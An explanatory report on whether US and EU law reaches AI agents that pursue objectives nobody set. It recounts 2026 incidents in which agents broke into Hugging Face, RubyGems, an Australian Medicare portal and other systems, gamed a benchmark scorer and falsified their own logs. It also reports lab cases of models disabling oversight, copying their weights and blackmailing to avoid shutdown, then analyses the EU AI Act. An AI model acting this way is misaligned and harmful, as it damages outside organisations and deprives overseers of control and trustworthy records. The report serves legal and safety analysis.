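# Do US and EU laws cover AI systems that pursue their own objectives?

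## What an independent objective is and how a law can reach it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. They write and run software, buy goods, search company records and send messages, and a person may look at the work only at the end. Sometimes a system pursues a goal that neither its maker nor its user asked for or would accept. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI systems the company was testing in July 2026 broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and took "dangerous actions that no human directed".

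The European Union has had a general statute on AI, the AI Act, since August 2024, although some of its duties start only in 2027 and 2028. As of December 2026, the United States had no federal counterpart. Several states have their own AI statutes, and older laws on computer crime and liability for harm also apply. Legislators wrote much of this law before AI systems of this sort were in wide use, so whether it covers them depends on its wording and timing.

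### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is a trained network, a program that turns inputs such as text into outputs. Engineers run it on a vast number of examples and adjust its internal numerical settings until the outputs improve, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for this reason, developers cannot fully predict or control what a model will do. An AI system is one or more models together with the software, filters and interface through which people use them. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other parts.

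*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, carries out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". An agent runs in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model outputs an action, such as opening a web page. The software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, whose next output takes it into account. The loop repeats until the goal is met or the software reaches a limit.

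An AI agent is a model plus added software, so a law can regulate either part. Staes-Polet (2025), in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, interprets the AI Act as regulating both, with one set of duties for whoever makes the model and another for whoever builds the system around it.

The word "agent" can mislead a lawyer, because in law an agent is someone who acts for another person with that person's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes clear that an AI agent, in the technical sense, need not be a legal person or have legal authority to do anything. Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven laws and policy frameworks in *Mind the Gap* and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. Existing laws mostly deal with agents under broader terms such as "AI system".

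### Autonomy and independent objectives

Autonomy here means pursuing an assigned goal without step-by-step instructions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which is the power to choose the goal and belongs only to the human user, from solution autonomy, which is the agent's power to choose how to reach it.

The line between ends and means is less clear than Reed and colleagues' two terms suggest. Their account makes an agent with its own objective look almost impossible, but a means works as a smaller goal once an agent adopts it. An agent told to finish a report may first have to get a password, free up storage or keep a program running, and nobody has reviewed those intermediate goals. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) goes further and denies that people fully set even the final goal. It argues that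 an AI pursues a task as it understands the task, and that this understanding comes from training, instructions and stored memories that no human fully controls or observes. Reed and colleagues themselves allow that an agent may break free of constraints that stand between it and its goal.

An independent objective is a goal, or a means to a goal, that an AI system pursues but that neither its developer nor its user set or would approve. The approval condition is needed because nearly every agent takes steps that nobody set. If a customer asks about one airline and the agent compares three, the agent has acted autonomously but has not pursued an independent objective, because the customer would approve of the comparison.

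An AI system "pursues" an objective when it keeps acting in ways that bring some outcome nearer and changes course when something blocks the way. This describes the system's behaviour and doesn't imply that it has an inner life. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns against reading such behaviour as a sign that today's systems are conscious, evil or plotting.

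Researchers disagree about whether autonomy comes in degrees. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats it as a continuous quantity with several dimensions, including freedom from outside control and the capacity to generate goals and means. Osmond and Jego object that autonomy is binary, since a program either runs in a loop or gives a single answer. Both can be right, because agents that run in a loop vary greatly in how many steps they may take before a person has to sign off. That number probably matters more in law than whether there is a loop, since a person who approved each step can be held responsible for it.

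### Unapproved means, mistaken goals and conflicting goals

Independent objectives come in three kinds, which three invented cases can illustrate.

A travel company tells its AI agent to get a customer's money back from a hotel. The hotel refuses, so the agent logs in to the hotel's payment system with an employee's password it found in a forwarded email and issues the refund itself. The agent is pursuing its assigned goal by means that nobody at the company wanted or approved. Some real incidents in 2026 look like this. Anthropic reviewed four cases in which its Claude models got into outsiders' computers during security tests, and found recklessness but no "goals beyond the assigned task".

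Suppose a landlord asks an agent to reduce the number of complaints about the heating, and the agent switches off the complaint form. The agent has a mistaken goal, which Bengio and colleagues say can arise in two ways. In goal misspecification, the stated goal is a poor stand-in for the real one. In one experiment, researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems became better at persuading the people grading them without getting more answers right. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal in training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An agent's goal can also change while it works, as in the Hugging Face break-in, where some agents dropped their own tasks and took up goals from other agents.

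The third case involves a software company that plans to replace the agent running its servers with a newer version. The agent copies itself to an outside account and deletes the record of the transfer. This is a conflicting goal, one the developer is actively trying to prevent. Bengio and colleagues report similar behaviour in laboratory tests, where models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In at least one study, researchers gave a model what they said were its own code and weights (the numerical settings that make up a trained model), and the model copied them to new servers. CSIS notes that researchers deliberately staged the conflict in many such experiments. The findings are good evidence that a system can behave this way, but they don't reliably show how often it will.

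The categories can be hard to tell apart. Suppose an agent turns off a monitoring program that was slowing down its assigned work. It could be using an unapproved means to its assigned goal or pursuing a conflicting goal, and the act looks the same from outside. Asking the model doesn't help much because, as Reed and colleagues point out, a model's explanation of its own reasoning need not be true. A law that covered only one category would therefore be hard to enforce.

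None of the three is by itself a loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. The travel company can switch its agent off at any moment, so a law that covered only loss of control would not apply to the hotel break-in.

Osmond and Jego doubt that any of this requires talking about a system's own purposes. They argue that an agent can do only what its instructions and tools permit, so if it reaches data it should not have, the developer failed to set proper access controls. They seem largely right about who could have prevented the harm. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But the argument describes agents' behavior less well, because agents at OpenAI worked around controls the company had put in place. Legislators need not choose between the two views,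 because agents' attempts to get around controls are a reason to require better ones.

### What legal consequences depend on

Legal consequences mostly depend on what an AI system is for, how capable it is, what harm followed, or what a person intended. Few statutes base them on the system's own objectives.

Each of these tests treats the hotel break-in differently. Under a purpose test, the company deployed a customer-service assistant, which probably falls outside the uses that EU legislators treat as high-risk. A capability test depends on the model behind the agent, perhaps on the amount of computation used to train it, and gives the same result whether or not the agent misbehaves. A harm test depends on the money and data the hotel lost, and an intent test depends on what the company's staff intended, which was a refund. The agent's choice of a break-in as its method does not decide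 the outcome under any of the four tests. The phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" appears in the AI Act's definition of an AI system, where it helps determine what the Act covers but does not prohibit anything.

This is not necessarily a defect, because purpose and harm are much easier to prove than a machine's objective, and a rule against break-ins can apply regardless of what led to the break-in. The law leaves a gap when a system with a harmless purpose does something nobody intended and causes a kind of damage the law does not list.

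Conflicting goals are likely to be the hardest for a law to reach, because there may be no instruction to trace back to anyone and the developer is likely to hold most of the evidence. When an agent uses unapproved means, someone at least asked for the result and decided what the agent could access.

Reed and colleagues argue that regulators hold people responsible for an activity on the assumption that those people know its risks and can control them. AI agents weaken both parts of that assumption, and the remaining knowledge is divided across the supply chain. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while users know how they use the models but may never hear about the failures.

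### Before harm, alongside it and after it

Three kinds of law are in play, and they differ chiefly in when they apply.

Product rules apply before harm occurs, by requiring a seller to show that a product meets certain requirements before it reaches customers. The AI Act's rules for AI systems follow this pattern, with risk tiers that depend on intended use and checks modelled on EU product-safety law (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Such rules need neither a victim nor a guilty mind, which helps when no human meant any harm. But they depend on someone foreseeing the risks. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear bounds when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that the human roles around it are distinct. Its example of how agents strain these assumptions is an experiment in which Anthropic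 had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and at one point proposed to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A pre-sale check on shop software would probably not have tested for that. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones, and most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems.

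Duties to disclose and report apply during both development and use. They require a company to publish how it manages certain risks, or to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. Legislators can name a behaviour in these duties without knowing how to prevent it. But a company can report only what it notices, and testing has become less dependable. Casper and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which examined a version of Claude and found that its output often mentioned being in a test. Apollo concluded that its results could not offer reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions. Product rules that rely on testing before sale have the same problem.

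Liability and criminal law apply after harm, when a court looks for a person at fault. People are not responsible for everything their human agents or machines do; as Reed and colleagues explain, responsibility depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions they took. Crimes also usually require a particular state of mind. Arbel and colleagues use an invented case to show how hard it can be to find someone at fault. A man taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up his home internet. The app's agents call in other companies' agents, and together they route his traffic through nearby networks, one of which belongs to a defence contractor. Three months later the FBI comes to his door about a felony under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime statute. He knew almost nothing about what the agents were doing, several developers supplied parts of the chain, and some of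 the agents no longer exist.

Scholars disagree about what cases like this show. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whose view Arbel and colleagues quote and dispute, holds that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI causes injury. Arbel and colleagues reply that penalties for humans will often be inadequate because AI agents act in ways that no human reviews, so the law should give the agents incentives of their own. Balkin's account fits the law in force in December 2026, which places duties and penalties on people and organisations.

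*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that many civil and criminal rules rest on distinctively human characteristics. To apply those rules to AI systems as defendants, lawyers would have to work out what "intent" means for an algorithm or how a "reasonable robot" behaves. The paper describes an alternative in which developers design agents to refrain from anything that would be a legal wrong if a human did it.

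### Four questions for each law

Whether a given law reaches an independent objective comes down to four questions.

1. What does it regulate? A law may attach to a model, a system, a particular use, a company, or an act such as entering a computer without permission. One agent can fall under several of these headings, or under none.

2. Does it name the behaviour? Some laws refer to loss of control or something close to it, and each words it differently. Where the text has only general terms, a regulator or a court must decide how far they stretch.

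3. When do its duties begin? This takes two dates: the day the law takes effect, and the event in the life of a model or system that sets the duties running, which might be training, first supply to customers or an accident. A model still under test inside its developer's own walls, as OpenAI's were in July 2026, may not have reached that event.

4. Who must answer, and with what penalty? It could be the developer, the business that built a product on the model, or the person who gave the instruction. The penalty could be a fine, an order to withdraw the product, damages or prison, and a duty with no penalty behind it depends on the company's goodwill.

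## The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents left their assigned tasks

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems without being told to. Most of these incidents happened during training or testing rather than customer use. The break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented, and much of the legal argument concerns it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

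In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of problems that tests whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated what happened. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these problems and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI published no count of its own but called the figure of about 700 accurate, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

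Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that a small number of OpenAI staff used internally. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. OpenAI (2026) called the research model a "pre-release model" in its first public statement, on 21 July, but a week later said it was a prototype the company had never intended to release. Whether OpenAI intended to release the model could matter under a law whose duties begin when a model is first supplied.

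OpenAI ran both models with reduced safeguards, leaving out the filters that stop its public products from carrying out risky hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It relied on isolation from the internet to contain them, but the agents left their test environment, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, got into the systems that run Hugging Face's service.

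According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and its internal messaging platform. They also altered one private repository, though the change never went into a product, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Outside Hugging Face, they got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used another organisation's user account to store material for the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, they also broke into OpenAI, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

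The documented harm is stolen data and credentials, plus the work of cleaning up. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Nobody died or was injured and no critical infrastructure failed, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank.

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It stopped the activity and announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had got in, but it did not know whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network. Staff connected this to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day, and went public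 on 21 July. OpenAI's statement that day credited its own security team with discovering the activity. That is true of the 19 July alert, but Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days earlier.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that the run need not stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. Staff repaired the service, and testing resumed on 7 July. The company concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, a concession that may matter in a dispute over what it could have foreseen.

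### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first explanation was that the agents wanted the answers to the test. But Wijk and colleagues report that within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any of their tasks. The agents had read about the benchmark online and wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had found the answer. By this account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In its August account, OpenAI still treats looking up solutions as a primary driver, though it also describes the agents' long efforts to satisfy a check that its scorer did not make.

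On either version, this was mostly a case of pursuing an assigned goal by unapproved means. OpenAI asked for a passing score, and the agents pursued one in a way the instructions ruled out. Wijk and colleagues note that perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks could not be solved by permitted means, and that agents given those tasks were the most likely to look for a way to cheat. Some recorded that they were overstepping. "This is arguably unauthorized," one wrote in its reasoning about the attack, before weighing the goal against the risk. A note like that would be strong evidence of intent if a human employee wrote it, but here it shows only that the relevant limit figured in the model's reasoning and did not stop it.

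The other two kinds of independent objective are harder to find in this case. A number of agents drifted somewhat towards mistaken goals, running experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would produce information for the group. The evidence for conflicting goals is weaker. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained false entries, all of them small trials as far as the investigators could tell. In the cases they saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer and never about deceiving people. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives but less so about the result, because human investigators depend on the same records.

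### Limits of the outside investigation

According to Platformer, a technology newsletter, OpenAI gave the three researchers access voluntarily, and no rule required it to publish so much detail. OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation, which took place over six days on its premises. The researchers examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, though almost all their data came from 7 July onwards. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which the company had added. The questions did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion extended, whether similar incidents had happened before, or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry.

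OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it took out some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators state that, apart from removals they mark in the text, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model itself, and they worked from data that OpenAI had selected, about 1,300 agent records and a copy of the messages. Nobody could read that much text in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They acknowledge that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing.

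The figures of 1,200 and 700 are probably about right despite these limits, because the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to their senders and concluded that they had the records of agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant traffic. Their account of why the agents acted as they did deserves more caution. OpenAI's own report is also incomplete on this point, because it omits the exact prompt its researchers used, as Forlini (2026) observed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

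### RubyGems in May

RubyGems is a public service where programmers download software packages for the Ruby language. On 11 and 12 May, somebody submitted more than 2,000 junk packages to it. RubyGems closed new registrations on 12 May, deleted more than 500 malicious packages, and reopened registrations on 16 May. Smaller batches followed in late May and on 18 June.

The public knew about the attack from the start, but not who was behind it. Four months later, on 11 September, the researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx published evidence that OpenAI agents were responsible. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and that in June the agents targeted 49 of the same files as agents that had taken over a German wiki forum in May. OpenAI had already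 confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

The researchers call their evidence circumstantial, and RubyGems says it cannot tell who wrote the packages. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since confirmed its agents were involved and describes their work as benign. The assignment may well have been benign, since the agents were apparently collecting meeting calendars and other papers from British councils, all of them already public. But the agents ran code on a documentation server they should not have been using and tried to steal users' access keys. One agent labelled its own package a "malicious crawler". Because the agents used harmful means to carry out an apparently harmless task, this is one of the year's clearest examples of the first kind of independent objective.

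It isn't known whether the agents obtained any keys, and it isn't clear what OpenAI knew. The researchers report that OpenAI had not told RubyGems about its own role before they published. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026), the software developer Simon Willison infers that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face incident, or found it and did not disclose it.

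### Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a website where Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme, publishes statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails that the government tabled in parliament. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes it as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Again, the agent looks to have used unapproved means to carry out a research task that an ordinary analyst might have been given.

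OpenAI said the agent read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the weakness existed, which supports the account of how the agent got in but does not show what it took. Three other government systems were affected, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises press reports.

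OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, in a review that followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, at an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email the next day, but the Prime Minister's office did not hear of the incident until 19 September. The government made it public on 24 September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. The company had wanted to finish investigating before it told anyone, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

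### Anthropic's and Google's incidents

Anthropic has acknowledged that its Claude models got into the systems of three outside organisations during pre-release tests, and its review of such episodes covers four cases. It disclosed them in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own in the same period. Anthropic found that the Claude models were only reckless, but it was judging its own models.

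Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Gemini was most likely using unapproved means to complete its assigned task, but this is an inference from the fact that it was working on a test. Unlike in the other cases, the company that made the model was not the one running it, so a law must assign responsibility to one or both of them.

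### How long disclosure took

The table shows the number of days from the first known intrusion to the day the public learned whose agents were involved. For RubyGems, the count starts on 5 May, the date the researchers give for the first package.

| Incident | Status of the model | Documented harm | Days to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Internal research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model; both in an internal test | Commands run on 41 servers; credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories taken | 10 |
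| RubyGems, May and June | OpenAI agents, model unnamed | New registrations closed for four days; attempted theft of access keys | 129 |
| Medicare portal, June | Internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards | Non-public program files read; no sign of access to patient records | 97 |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Claude models in tests before release | Unauthorised access to outside systems | Disclosed between late July and late August |
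| Google, three companies | Gemini, in an outside laboratory's test | Unauthorised access to three companies' systems | Nearly two months |

The totals combine the delay in noticing an incident with the delay in telling others, and a law may treat the two very differently. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and then at least another 29 to tell the Australian government. In the Hugging Face case, it took eight days to notice that something was wrong and one more to recognise its own agents, and it then told Hugging Face at once. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the delay in telling others.

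## EU rules for AI systems, which depend on the intended purpose

Unlike its separate rules for general-purpose models, the AI Act's rules for AI systems depend mainly on a system's intended purpose, the use its provider specifies. This is the main difficulty in applying them to agents that stray from their tasks. The agents that got into RubyGems and Australia's Medicare portal, for example, were apparently doing research, a purpose the Act does not treat as high-risk.

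### How agents meet the definition of an AI system

The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) of the Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets it phrase by phrase in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). These guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

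The system must be "machine-based", as all software is, and must operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The Commission excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand, so a program that turns typed input into a recommendation meets the autonomy requirement, and an agent that works for hours on its own easily does. Osmond and Jego's objection to treating autonomy as a matter of degree doesn't affect whether a system meets this requirement. The degree matters later, when a provider decides how much oversight a system needs. A system also "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so the definition covers systems whether or not they go on learning in use.

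The Act's phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" comes closest to the idea of an independent objective. The Commission reads explicit objectives as goals that a developer writes into the system, such as a score to maximise, and implicit objectives as goals that an observer can infer from the system's behaviour. Implicit objectives may arise from training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. The agent that kept going to the coin's old position had an implicit objective. A developer therefore cannot escape the Act by showing that nobody chose the goal its system pursued. The Act's preamble adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, but the main duties depend on the purpose, and the Act has no separate rules for objectives.

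Finally, the system must infer from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can influence its surroundings. This probably covers an agent's actions, because the words "such as" leave the list open and each action starts as a model's output, which the surrounding software then carries out. One lawmaker doubted that a definition built around outputs covers actions. Officials later assured the lawmaker that the Act covers agents, but Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act*, a security company's commentary, points out that they did not address whether actions are outputs.

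Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent meets every element of the definition. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission agrees that the existing definitions are enough, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

### Prohibited practices and transparency duties

Few duties apply to a system merely because it counts as an AI system. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, and the Commission singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities as particularly relevant to agents. Complying with these bans may require safeguards in an agent's design. The manipulation ban covers techniques whose objective or effect is to distort a person's behaviour, so it might apply to an agent that nobody told to manipulate. For example, if a sales agent finds that it closes more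 deals by frightening elderly customers, its provider could be in breach, provided significant harm was reasonably likely. Article 5 does not mention breaking into computers, self-copying or resistance to correction.

The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. People must be able to learn that they are dealing with an AI system, and providers must mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Other duties cover deepfakes and systems that recognise emotions. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July. The duties require disclosure but do not limit what an AI system does afterwards.

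Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice, and 15 million euros or 3 per cent for breaching the transparency duties or the main high-risk duties. The higher figure applies to large companies.

### How a system comes to count as high-risk

Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. It can also have an intended purpose listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

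Within those areas, only the uses listed in Annex III count as high-risk, though the Commission can amend the list. For infrastructure, the list covers AI that an operator installs as a safety component in running, for example, a water or electricity supply. An agent that breaks into the same supply from outside does not become high-risk by doing so, because no provider intended it to be used there.

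Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, leave the provider to make the initial assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, under the supervision of national authorities. If the intended purpose does not include a use listed in Annex III, the system cannot be high-risk under that annex. Whether a human checks the system's work does not affect whether its purpose is on the list.

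Relying on the intended purpose could make classification easy to avoid. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether the provider's own description is decisive or authorities may look at how customers actually use an agent, though they think the draft guidelines add much-needed clarity. Under the guidelines, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A provider cannot rely on a disclaimer in its terms of service if its advertising promotes the excluded use. This closes an obvious loophole, but the evidence of a system's purpose is still mostly what the provider says about it.

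Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose purpose is on the list but whose role is minor, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human decision. It never exempts systems that profile people.

### Human oversight and robustness

The Act allows high-risk systems, but the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep logs and show that the system conforms to the Act before supplying it.

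Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. They must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Oversight must match the risks, the context of use and the system's level of autonomy. Of the rules for AI systems, Article 14 comes closest to a duty to prevent loss of control, although it does not use that phrase.

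Gardhouse and colleagues consider human oversight ill-suited to systems that people buy because they work without supervision. OpenAI's experience in June 2026 gives this view some support, since its on-call staff could have stopped the agents but did not recognise that they should. Nannini and colleagues also see a risk that reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) will produce agents that evade oversight.

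Their suggested remedy is to sort an agent's possible actions in advance by the kind of decision each involves. Software would then choose the right oversight for each action as it came up, using live information such as the model's confidence. A recruiter could approve every rejection, for example, without also approving every calendar entry. This seems more practical than asking someone to watch everything, but it depends on the software correctly identifying rejections.

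Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions and make the system "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act uses these properties as stand-ins for what people want, which is an agent that behaves as they expect. Much of an agent's work also has no right answer against which to measure accuracy.

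Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude access to a simulated company's emails and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. Claude learned from the emails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. Claude had identified its assigned goal correctly, so a measure of accuracy might not detect a problem. Gardhouse and colleagues think the robustness requirement comes closest to covering this behavior. A regulator could argue that blackmail is an error of the kind a resilient system should avoid, but Article 15 does not expressly require a system to pursue its goal by acceptable means.

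### The postponement of the high-risk duties

None of the duties in the last few paragraphs applied in December 2026, because the EU had postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, the Omnibus was signed on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the Annex III duties were due to begin.

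| Rules for AI systems | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Prohibitions added by the Omnibus | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for most; 2 December 2026 for marking content from certain systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
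| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into specifications that engineers can follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The other standards, including those on human oversight and robustness, were still in development. Nannini and colleagues report that the drafters have recognised agents as a distinct challenge. They also cite an earlier warning from The Future Society, a think tank, that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents.

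The delay may keep some systems outside the high-risk rules even after the new dates. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, systems already on the market before a cut-off date come under those rules only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. Developers update agents often, so many agents will probably lose this exemption. But if an agent's behaviour changes in a way that nobody designed, that would not obviously count as a design change.

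### A shopping agent, a hiring agent and an office assistant

Three invented products show how the rules work once they all apply.

A start-up sells an app whose agent compares prices and orders household goods. The start-up is the provider because it supplies the system under its own name. The intended purpose is shopping, which Annex III does not list. The start-up must avoid the prohibited practices and, if the agent chats with people, make clear that it is an AI. A family using the app has no deployer duties, because the Act counts only professional users as deployers. If the agent breaks into a retailer's server to find a discount code, other laws may apply, but the agent's risk class under the AI Act stays the same.

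If the start-up lets its agent choose a plumber as well as a kettle, it may be selling a high-risk system. The Commission's draft guidelines class as high-risk, for example, an online platform that uses AI to rank self-employed service providers for consumers, because the ranking affects those people's access to work. Under the guidelines, a system that compares offers rather than people may fall outside the high-risk class, as long as it does not in effect select or exclude the person. That distinction will be hard to draw for a plumber who works alone.

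The second product is an agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants, books interviews and drafts rejection letters. The software company that sells it is the provider, and each employer that uses it is a deployer. Ranking applicants is on the Annex III list, even if a recruiter can overrule the ranking. An agent that only booked interviews would be exempt, but the company cannot gain the exemption by splitting ranking and booking between two agents. Under the draft guidelines, agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system.

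From 2 December 2027, the company must meet all the high-risk requirements, and each employer must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the agent. Until then, the main limits on the agent come from other laws, in particular the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions about people. If in 2028 the agent found a password in an applicant's attachments and used it to read her private messages, the company would have to show how it had assessed and limited such risks, even though nobody intended this to happen. The logs should help investigators reconstruct what happened. The high-risk rules therefore cover independent objectives in this kind of agent, at least indirectly.

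The third product is a general office assistant that handles email, calendars and documents. An office manager at a small firm tells it to clear the backlog in a shared inbox, which contains forty job applications. The assistant ranks the applicants, invites five to interviews and rejects the rest. The manager wanted a tidy inbox and would not have approved of this.

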